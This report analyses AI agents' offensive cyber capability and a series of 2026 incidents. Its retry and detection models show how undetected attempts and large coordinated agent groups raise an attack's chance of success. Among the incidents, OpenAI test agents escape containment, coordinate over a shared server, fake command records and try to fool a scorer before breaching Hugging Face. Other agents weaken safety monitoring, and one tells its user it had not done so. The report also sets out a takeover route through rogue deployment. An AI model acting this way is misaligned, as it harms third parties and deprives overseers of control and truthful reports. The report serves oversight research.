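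Feedback made retries more useful on some tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from many subjects, repeated answers raised the success rate by 25 percentage points when models learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they did not. On FrontierMath, which has advanced mathematics problems, the gains were only 7.5 points with feedback and 5.3 without. An agent attacking a network gets some feedback automatically, because programs run or fail and attempts to access a machine succeed or fail, but it may get much less when it misunderstands the network as a whole.

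Ord later changed his mind about the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he concludes that an agent's risk of failure probably falls during a task. If so, agents that survive the early part of a long attack would be more likely to complete it than the half-life rule suggests.

However, the measured failure rate can fall over time even if no agent's risk does. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour on half of all tasks, and a 5% chance on the other half. In the first hour, 27.5% of attempts fail. By the fifth hour, most attempts at the hard tasks have already ended, so the remaining attempts are mostly at easy tasks, and only 8% of them fail in that hour.

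Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the usual graphs of success against task length can't rule out a hazard that stays constant or even rises within each task. His solution is to compare repeated runs of the same task. If tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, two runs of one task will tend to succeed or fail together. The strength of this tendency helps to distinguish the effect of some tasks being easier from the effect of agents improving during a task.

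When Zhao applied this method to METR's data, he found no model for which the risk clearly fell. In METR's older data, the five most capable models showed signs of a rising risk, as would happen if early mistakes caused later ones. In the newer data, the signs of a rise disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. His method also assumes several things the data can't confirm, including that runs of the same task are independent.

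A real rise in risk could also mean that long tasks are harder for AI than the time humans take on them suggests, so it would not prove that errors compound. Zhao says that to tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to test agents on several lengths of the same task. AISI's network test comes close to this because AISI records how many steps each run completes. With hundreds of runs per model instead of ten, researchers could see whether failures cluster at particular steps or become more common as a run goes on.

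### Starting again

An agent that fails can also start a new run. If each run has a 30% chance of success, three independent runs give a 66% chance that at least one succeeds, and five give 83%. For the newer version of Mythos Preview, with a 60% chance per run, the chances are 94% and 99%.

The uncertainty in the 0.3 figure carries over to these results. At least one of five runs would succeed only about 30% of the time if the per-run success rate is 7%, the low end of the range, and almost always if it is 65%, the high end.

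More runs can be cheap. AISI puts the cost of a full run at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another downloadable model. An attacker could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. But DeepSeek V4-Pro completed fewer steps than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released seven months earlier, and more runs don't help if the model can't pass one of the required steps.

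A fresh run also loses all the progress of the last one, so an agent that was stuck at step 18 has to repeat the first 17 steps before it can try that step again. But the new run may avoid a wrong assumption that the old one was stuck with.

McFadyen and colleagues measured this trade-off on five sets of problems, though not on the 32-step network. They compared one long run with ten short ones that shared the same total budget, and counted the ten as a success if any of them succeeded:

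| Problems | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Fresh runs helped most with the two sets of questions that models answered without tools. In the other three sets, the model works step by step in a computer environment, as in a network attack, and short runs often ended before the model had made much progress. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget. Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench.

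For an attack as long as AISI's, it is probably best to give each run enough budget to finish and to restart only when it stops making progress. The earlier version of Mythos Preview was still gaining steps at 100 million tokens, so it might have done better with longer runs. The newer version had levelled off by then at an average below the full 32 steps, which suggests that restarting its unfinished runs would have helped more than giving them extra tokens.

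### Why hard tasks gain least from retries

The 83% figure for five runs applies to an agent that has a 30% chance of success per run on this particular network. An attacker facing an unfamiliar network might know only that the agent succeeds 30% of the time across many networks. If the agent has a 60% chance per run on half of those networks and no chance on the rest, five runs give only a 49% chance of at least one success.

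METR's data show this kind of unevenness. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, which found that when the same model repeated the same task, its runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the results had been independent, this would have happened only about 60% of the time.

The same tendency makes even a single retry less useful. At the task length where a model succeeds half the time, it would have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in two independent runs. Zhao's median estimate for the leading models in METR's newer data implies that the chance is below 60%, so a second run would succeed less than one time in five after a first failure.

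Humanity's Last Exam shows a similar gap. If cutting the budget to a tenth halved a model's chance on each question, from 42% to 21%, and all the questions were equally hard, ten short runs would solve 90% of them. In fact they solved 61%, probably because the hardest questions remained unsolved, as in the earlier research on repeated sampling.

A better model can succeed where retries with a weaker one fail. In December 2026, AISI published results for Zero Energy, a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route through it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra finished all 11 that were not cut short by a technical fault. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never finished, and more runs would probably have helped it little.

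### A network that nobody defends

The Last Ones shows that some agents can carry out a long attack on a small, vulnerable network without human help. AISI says it can't tell from this whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The test measures how often agents succeed when failures have no consequences, so it can't give a value for h.

Two agents with the same score could do very differently against a defender. The agent with a 28% chance of success per try and ten tries at each step finishes 30% of its runs on the undefended network. If 1% of its tries were failures that ended the campaign, it would finish 11%, and at 5% it would finish 0.3%. An agent that had a 96.3% chance of success at each step and never retried would still finish 30% in both cases, because any failure already ends its run. To predict how an agent would do against a defender, testers would need to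 count its failed actions and estimate how many a defender would notice.

Even that count might be misleading, because AISI's agents had no reason to avoid detection. An agent that expected defenders might make fewer or less noticeable attempts, which could lower h but could also make the attack slower or less likely to succeed. In July 2026, AISI also reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so an agent's score may partly reflect shortcuts that would not exist on a real network.

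Zero Energy is a somewhat better guide because its machines had automatic protection. But according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), no person or AI was watching for attacks and responding to them. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

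The results do indicate how quickly such a team would have to act. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4. A team that noticed the attack at the start and needed 24 hours to shut it down would have stopped a typical run by GPT-6 Astra before it finished, but not one by GPT-6.2 Astra.

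## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody was trying to stop the agents in AISI's simulated networks, but here staff at both companies noticed parts of what was happening. The incident therefore shows what can happen when defenders detect an AI's attempts.

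OpenAI published a technical report on August 26. An independent account by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, came out the same day. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had about 1,300 transcripts, which record what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote down.

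OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it could remove non-public information from their report and limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cases they point out. They could not run the main model themselves and did not examine OpenAI's security response.

The investigators also had far too much material to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that it made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and may have made the agents' teamwork look more impressive than it was. Until the third visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which covered roughly 30% of the messages about the attack.

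### An impossible task and a shared server

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. From July 7 it launched tens of thousands of agents, and many ran for several days. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

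Some of the tasks were impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% can't be solved in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

The agents all installed software from one internal server, and on July 8 some of them discovered that they could leave messages on it. That evening, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

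Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and OpenAI's scoring system would have accepted it. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent most of the next few days trying to get past that check.

### Failed attempts and new methods

A second agent with the same task and a larger budget soon took over the first agent's notes. It assigned work to hundreds of other agents, mainly on three approaches: replacing the target program with an easier one, falsifying the record of their actions, and interfering with the scorer.

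None of these produced a reliable way to cheat. The agents built easier versions of many target programs and placed them on the server, but never got the test to load them. They learned to fake the results of some commands, and at least 96 transcripts contain fakes. The fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. The agents also wanted to delete earlier evidence that they had seen the flag, but there is no sign that they managed it before July 14.

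Hugging Face was another possible source of information about the scorer. On July 10, an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face that people had accidentally exposed online. Other agents tried to open accounts, apparently without success, and asked for access to private datasets. A few of the access requests succeeded, and others got no answer. Hugging Face also rejected some agents as bots.

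Early on July 11, the agent that had found the credentials discovered a way to make a Hugging Face server reveal private data. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it for the others, and hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. By that afternoon, one agent could run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. By early the next morning, agents had administrator-level access to parts of the company's systems. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

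Around 01:30 on July 12, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect that some outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. The agents had been looking for a general way to fool the scorer, but they didn't find one in the period the investigators studied.

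### When one agent fails and the others continue

On July 9, an agent offered to run an experiment that might crash its own machine. It said it would report back, but its run and its transcript ended right after the experiment. Within about ten minutes, other agents had concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

The formula for retries shows how much this can matter. In the earlier example, an AI must pass five stages, and each attempt has a 0.1 chance of success and a 0.01 chance of ending the whole campaign. Suppose each attempt also has a 0.3 chance of ending the run of the agent that makes it. An agent working alone then passes each stage with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01 + 0.3), or about 0.24, and all five with probability of about 0.0009.

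If another agent can always take over at the same stage, crashes no longer affect the chance of success, which goes back up to 0.62. A successful campaign loses about 14 agents on average, and a group of 1,200 could easily continue without them.

But replacements must be able to use what the lost agents achieved. If each new agent had to start again at the first stage, even an endless supply would succeed only about 3% of the time, because the group would need many more attempts and each would give the defenders another chance to stop it. In this example, shared progress matters much more than the number of agents.

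A group can also run experiments that no single agent could. The scorer started only after an agent had submitted its answer, when the agent was about to be shut down. Several agents therefore left programs behind to send information about the scorer to the message board. Many attempts failed, but on July 11 an agent with help from several others sent back part of the command that started the scorer.

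Sharing also spread mistakes. Hundreds of agents worked from the same false belief about the scorer, so adding agents did not add independent chances of success. The investigators say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them, but they think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time.

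A large group is also easier to notice than a lone agent. In early July, before the Hugging Face attack, agents sent so many requests to the shared server that it crashed, which led OpenAI to investigate.

### Agents that gave up their runs, and the few that refused

Many of the experiments depended on agents that were willing to fail their own tasks. Some agents acted as recruiters and looked for others that had little budget left, or that had already seen the flag and so believed the scorer would disqualify them. The agents they looked for thought they had little to lose. One agent still had a very large budget but agreed to end its run after others pressed it, reasoning that its prospects might already be "near zero".

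Other agents were less willing. One promised to take part in a risky experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise because the result could "save hundreds". The first agent's reasoning suggests that it gave in, but Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it went ahead. The agent that had first proposed leaving programs behind to observe the scorer removed its own program minutes before submitting its answer, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

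Refusals to attack Hugging Face were rare. The investigators counted 533 agents as active on the message board at the time, and more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack. One agent decided that the activity was malicious and that it should stay out. Another continued the attack but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. In a third case, an agent asked the group for permission to email a dataset's owner but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering. Many others wrote that the attack was outside their task, or questioned whether it was ethical, but carried on.

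No agent is known to have alerted a human. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some reasoned that it was not their task. Others saw no obvious way to report the problem and did not look for one, or raised it on the message board instead.

This silence is striking in a group of 1,200 agents. If each had independently had even a 1% chance of alerting someone, at least one almost certainly would have. But the agents were mostly copies of one model in similar situations, so their decisions were probably far from independent. Aum's leaders had to worry that a member might talk, but a group of AI copies may not have this weakness unless developers train the model to report misconduct and give it an easy way to do so.

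### Who noticed, and when

Some of this behaviour began in May. According to OpenAI, an agent left a note on the shared server on May 12, asking for a file that it needed for its training task but could not reach. Other agents found such notes and began to answer them. By May 26, agents had used information from these exchanges to reach the internet.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
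|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the messages and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI's report mentions no response |
| June 27 | An alert led OpenAI's responders to ExploitGym agents that were using the server to exchange messages and reach other systems | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | After the server crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | Replaced the server, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed testing on July 7 |
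| July 13 | Hugging Face was dealing with an intrusion | Locked the agents out, and announced the attack on July 16 |
| July 19 | An alert showed unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Investigated, stopped the ExploitGym runs and linked the activity to Hugging Face on July 20 |

The investigators did not check OpenAI's detection and response, so most of this timeline rests on the company's own account. That account reflects poorly on OpenAI, which "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

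June 27 was probably the best opportunity to stop the attempt. The agents had gained administrator control of the server only the day before. The responders had already traced the activity to the right test, found the messages and partly understood the attempt, but they let the test continue for another week. OpenAI says that even on July 5 and 6, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. Either the responders' finding never reached those leaders, or nobody explained its significance.

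OpenAI's stronger response on July 5 was to replace the server, which erased the old messages and blocked the weaknesses OpenAI knew about but left the agents' behaviour unchanged. Less than two days after the new server came online, agents had reached the internet again. They later got wider access through a flaw OpenAI had not known about, and they also set up new message boards. In terms of the retry model, OpenAI had blocked one method and then given similar agents new attempts.

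Whether the June and July activity belongs to one campaign is debatable. There is no evidence that the July agents had read the old messages or inherited a plan. But OpenAI says that the research model was trained while earlier agents were using the message board, and that this training sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels and probing their surroundings. The tendency to behave this way could therefore survive even when OpenAI ended every run and erased every message.

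A clearer case of inheritance came on July 19, when agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server and used them to regain administrator access. Hugging Face had already ended the attack on its own systems, but nobody had removed the keys and code from OpenAI's. The alert that day led OpenAI to stop the test, 22 days after its responders had first traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym.

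OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But an earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had stopped the test, and nobody did after the alert on June 27.

### Why the agents attacked

Early accounts said the agents were trying to steal answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for material that would help them pass the test, and OpenAI's technical report also says they were trying to find solutions online.

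Wijk and colleagues reached a somewhat different conclusion. They think the agents' main aim was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. GPT-5.6 Sol examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30.

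The investigators did not check these classifications closely, but their explanation fits the rest of the evidence better. The agents already knew how to calculate the flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. A stolen answer would not have helped them with the check they expected.

On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test. They were misaligned in that they did so in ways OpenAI had not intended and would have rejected, but the investigators found no sign that they were trying to gain power over people. Some willingly ended their own runs, which would be odd for an agent seeking lasting control. They mostly tried to hide from the scorer and automatic security checks, and the analysis found only rare, weak signs of reasoning about how to avoid detection by humans.

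The agents pursued this limited goal with broader methods. Of the same 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in gaining credentials or shared infrastructure. Some wrote that more general abilities would be useful to the group, without saying exactly what for. An AI seeking power would want many of these things.

### How close was this to a takeover?

Cotra, writing for herself rather than for METR, thinks the incident was a major warning. The cheating by AI systems that was publicly known six months earlier typically involved a single agent altering a test or reading a hidden answer. She felt that the Hugging Face incident was more than half of the way from that cheating to a full AI takeover.

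She did not mean that these agents had nearly taken over the world. The takeover route she has in mind starts with a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge or control. She expects leading models will probably be able to set one up within about six months. The agents could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer, more capable models. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents could gradually gain control of the company and the systems it builds. By then, governments and armies might also depend on those systems.

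The July agents didn't attempt this, but Cotra argues that they showed several of the necessary tendencies: they cooperated on a large scale, pursued projects that outlasted individual runs, and tried to falsify records. She thinks they could easily have been more secretive if they had been trying to fool people instead of a scorer. If later groups of agents hide better, there may not be another warning this clear.

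The figure of one half is the weakest part of her argument, because it is an impression of how far AI behaviour has moved, and nobody knows how long or difficult the remaining steps are. Of the five stages in the opening example, the agents clearly managed one, breaking into outside computer systems. They also ran programs on other people's machines, but they are not known to have obtained money, factories or a destructive weapon. Success at one required stage somewhat raises the estimated chance of success at the others, but it doesn't make them half complete.

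The agents' cooperation may also have depended on their situation. They had similar tasks, faced the same obstacle, and could all benefit from the same cheat. Taking over a company would require agents with different jobs to pursue a shared aim for months, often with nothing to gain for their own tasks. The sacrifices in July are some evidence that agents might do this, but many of the agents involved believed they had already failed, so they gave up less than it seems.

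It is also uncertain whether these agents could have stayed hidden. They crashed a server in early July, left tens of thousands of messages in one place and wrote down their plans. Agents that tried to hide from people would have to communicate less this way and would lose some of the advantage of working as a group. But the July agents made little effort to hide from people, and OpenAI still took 11 days to discover that they were active on its systems again.

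OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. It reports that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in its public products. These early results from the company's own tests are reassuring about the public products, but less so about Cotra's route, which begins inside an AI company, where researchers often run models without those protections.

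Cotra's case is strongest for the first step, the rogue deployment. By July 19, agents had administrator control of a group of OpenAI's own machines and access to some of its cloud credentials, even though they were not trying to establish themselves there. The incident doesn't show whether they could have kept that control once OpenAI was looking for them. OpenAI began removing their accounts and rebuilding the affected machines within about a day, and the agents are not known to have made any organised attempt to stop this.

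## What developers did after their agents were caught in 2026

OpenAI stopped the agents behind the Hugging Face attack in July. In September another of its agents reached the internet without permission, and by the end of that month similar breaches by models from Anthropic and Google were known. Most of the runs had finished before anyone noticed them, so detection came too late to stop them. Developers then paused training, closed weaknesses and added monitoring, but similar behaviour kept appearing.

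### Incidents from January to October

| Act (2026) | Noticed | By whom | What stopped | What resumed or recurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, and from April: Claude models enter real systems during security tests | July and August | Anthropic | Security tests of unreleased models, and riskier training | The tests and most of the training resumed. Newer models do similar things in simulation, but less often |
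| June 18: an OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | August | OpenAI | Some training, which OpenAI had already paused over Hugging Face | Training resumed in August. Another agent reached the internet in September |
| Reported August 4: Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol take unauthorised actions online | During or after the tests | AISI | Anthropic's outside security tests | The tests resumed under new rules |
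| September 20: an OpenAI agent reaches the internet during training | Within 15 minutes | OpenAI's monitors | The run, then training of the most capable models | Training resumed on October 1 |
| October 3 and 6: two OpenAI agents weaken monitoring | By October 21 | OpenAI | OpenAI began making its monitoring harder to disable | OpenAI is checking whether its agents tend to evade monitoring |
| October 20: about 40 agents probe Epoch AI's website | The same day | Epoch AI | Researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site | Some agents returned to the real site |

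OpenAI knew in August that its agent had breached a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but did not tell the Australian government until September 10, 84 days after the breach. OpenAI could therefore act on the breach at least ten days before the people who ran the portal. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reports that the agent accessed non-public files and wrote files to an internal government server, and that Australia is conducting a forensic investigation. Gemini models also breached systems during tests in May, which was confirmed only in September.

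In July, Anthropic started looking for breaches because of OpenAI's disclosure. It searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents on July 30. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. According to a later Anthropic assessment, the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 systems installed it.

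A configuration mistake had left Anthropic's tests connected to the internet, whereas AISI connected its agents deliberately. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of AISI's 122 runs. At that rate, a tester who did nine runs would more likely than not see unauthorised actions in at least one. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) counts 19 actions, most of them by Mythos 5 and two involving GPT-5.6 Sol.

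In one of these actions, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, and a maintainer rejected it. AISI found no real-world harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. The maintainer could only refuse the code, so it was up to AISI to stop the agent from trying elsewhere.

Many more cases may be unpublished. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company had told investigators of more than 80 losses of control but had made only 27 public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that not all of these were successful attacks and that no court has tested the claims. Companies have been searching their old records much harder since July, so the growing count doesn't show that agents are misbehaving more often.

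### What a late discovery costs

Suppose an agent makes one attempt an hour, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and nobody notices for 50 days. It makes 1,200 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. If somebody stops it after a day, the chance is 2.4%.

A large group can make the same 1,200 attempts much faster. About 1,200 agents used the message board in July, and if each of them made one attempt an hour, the group would need only an hour:

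| Time until somebody stops the attempts | Chance of success, one agent | Chance of success, 1,200 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | under 0.1% | 26% |
| 1 hour | 0.1% | 70% |
| 2 hours 45 minutes | 0.3% | 96% |
| 1 day | 2.4% | almost 100% |
| 50 days | 70% | almost 100% |
| 84 days | 87% | almost 100% |

One attempt an hour is a reasonable assumption. In the October incident at Epoch AI, a research organisation, about 40 agents made more than 200 attempts to reach restricted records in three hours, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, an average of nearly two attempts an hour per agent. The 0.1% is invented, and the figures for a group are probably too high because copies of one model tend to fail for the same reasons.

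The sum also leaves out later models, which can pick up a habit in training, as OpenAI's research model may have done. If OpenAI had acted on what it saw in May, it might have stopped the agents that already had the habit and also kept the research model from learning it.

Late disclosure also keeps other companies from preparing for a problem. On September 16, OpenAI published six reports of worrying behaviour by its models. It had known about some of the cases since May 25, more than 16 weeks earlier, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. OpenAI now plans to publish such reports sooner, even before it has fixed the problem.

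### OpenAI's pauses

Right after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in its research clusters whenever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could restart. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for completing them, on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that on August 18 many projects were still waiting for better security and the largest planned training run remained on hold.

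OpenAI's monitoring had not covered all training and testing in which models used tools. OpenAI extended it to all such work with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

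On September 20 an agent in training gained limited internet access and sent queries to a public chatbot. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the agent kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). California's complaint puts the delay at about two hours. By either figure, the response took at least four times as long as OpenAI's own rule allowed.

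That delay would make little difference with a single agent making one attempt an hour, but with 1,200 agents it would raise the chance of success in the table from 26% to 96%.

OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and stopped using them inside the company. It said it would resume only when confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI resumed training on October 1, with internet access barred.

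Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents used previously unknown flaws to reach the internet, and OpenAI then fixed those flaws, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. In this exercise, the agents' retries helped OpenAI because each success revealed a flaw to fix.

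A run of failures after the repairs would offer only limited reassurance. If 3,000 independent attempts all failed, OpenAI could be 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt was below 0.1%. But at 0.1%, 1,200 agents would still have a 70% chance of at least one success within an hour.

OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was reportedly more deceptive than earlier models in internal tests. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports that agents running on two publicly available models then weakened systems that monitor for misbehaviour, on October 3 and 6, while doing routine coding work inside OpenAI. One of the agents told its user that it had not done so. The incidents affected nobody outside the company. OpenAI said it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation", according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment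 As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026).

An agent that weakens monitoring lowers the stopping chance, h, for every later attempt, including attempts by other agents. In the five-stage example with unlimited retries and p = 0.1, lowering h from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the AI's chance of success from 3% to 62%. These two agents were not attempting a takeover, but the damage to the monitoring would be the same whatever their motive.

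### What Anthropic stopped and what it changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar pause. The company stopped outside security tests of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and suspended riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. By August 31 the tests and most of the training had resumed. Some training tasks were still on hold pending human review, and others pending a better monitor.

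The new monitor blocks an attempt to break out, ends the task and alerts a human, so the agent can't simply try again. Anthropic adapted the monitor for training because a model that earns rewards under a monitor might learn to evade it. Outside testers must now state which systems an agent may touch and check that each task has a solution. Impossible tasks had encouraged agents to look for other ways to succeed, as they did at OpenAI in July.

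Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. Its later assessment withdrew that claim and found that the models had played down evidence that the systems were real and were willing to cause harm to finish a task. Closing the internet connection would have prevented these incidents, but the models would still have had the same tendency in their next task.

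Newer Claude models show the tendency less. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Even at 30% per run, an agent has a 97% chance of taking such an action at least once in ten independent runs. Anthropic is cautious about these results because the newer models acted only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

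The assessment also found that Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught behaviour like that in the incidents. But a monitor that read the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real, the same bad reasoning that had led to the attack.

### Closing a route, stopping a model, removing a tendency

When OpenAI replaced its shared server in early July, it closed one route but left the agents free to look for others. Closing one route also failed to stop agents in October, in an experiment Trajectory Labs ran with Epoch AI's website. The company had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. After researchers moved the work to a copy of the site, some of the agents returned to the real one. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm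 this.

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra kept one model from the public, but it did not change the models already in use or prevent a successor. By December, AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Its results on a simulated network can't show whether it has the same tendency.

A response that covers every copy and successor of a model has to change how developers train their models. In February, Anthropic saw an early version of Mythos Preview learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. The company discarded three days of training, returned to a version from before the habit appeared, and changed the tasks that had led to it. In April, it stopped changing its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks.

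To test whether flawed training tasks can cause misbehavior, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that reward cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. This is good evidence that flawed training tasks can cause such behavior. But Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, so it can't be sure that it has removed the cause from later models.

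This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much these responses can differ. Suppose ten models share a tendency and together make 1,200 attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, spread evenly over four routes. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 70%.

- If developers close one route and the agents switch to the others, it stays at 70%. If those agents give up instead, it falls to 59%.
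- If developers stop one of the ten models, it falls to 66%.
- If they make all ten models a tenth as likely to try, it falls to 11%.

Blocking a step that all four routes share could work even better. OpenAI's October ban on internet access does this, although the agents that weakened the company's monitoring that month were working inside the company.

The steps a company takes after an incident can cover only its own models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that the industry needed tools to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries (Fortune, 2026).

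### Did the responses work?

OpenAI can point to a faster response in September, when the whole incident took less than three hours. In the summer, it took 22 days after the first warning to stop the ExploitGym test. OpenAI says its tests found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. It rejects California's charge of systematic neglect and says every large developer faces these risks, according to Inc. Russia (2026). It has also agreed to let outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, study its internal models and monitoring, though it can still withhold some material.

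Critics reply that developers are mostly improving containment. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, takes the September incident as a sign that the August measures were insufficient. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, calls focusing only on secure test environments a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that she wants common standards, enforced on every company, to stop models from being motivated to cheat.

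Outsiders also have trouble checking the repairs. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring in July and August, and found a flaw that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups have not verified this, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

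The developers and their critics are both partly right, because they are judging different things. The developers' strongest evidence is about how fast they notice and stop a run, while the critics' is about whether the next model will try. The September incident supports both, since OpenAI caught the agent quickly but it had still gone where it was not allowed.

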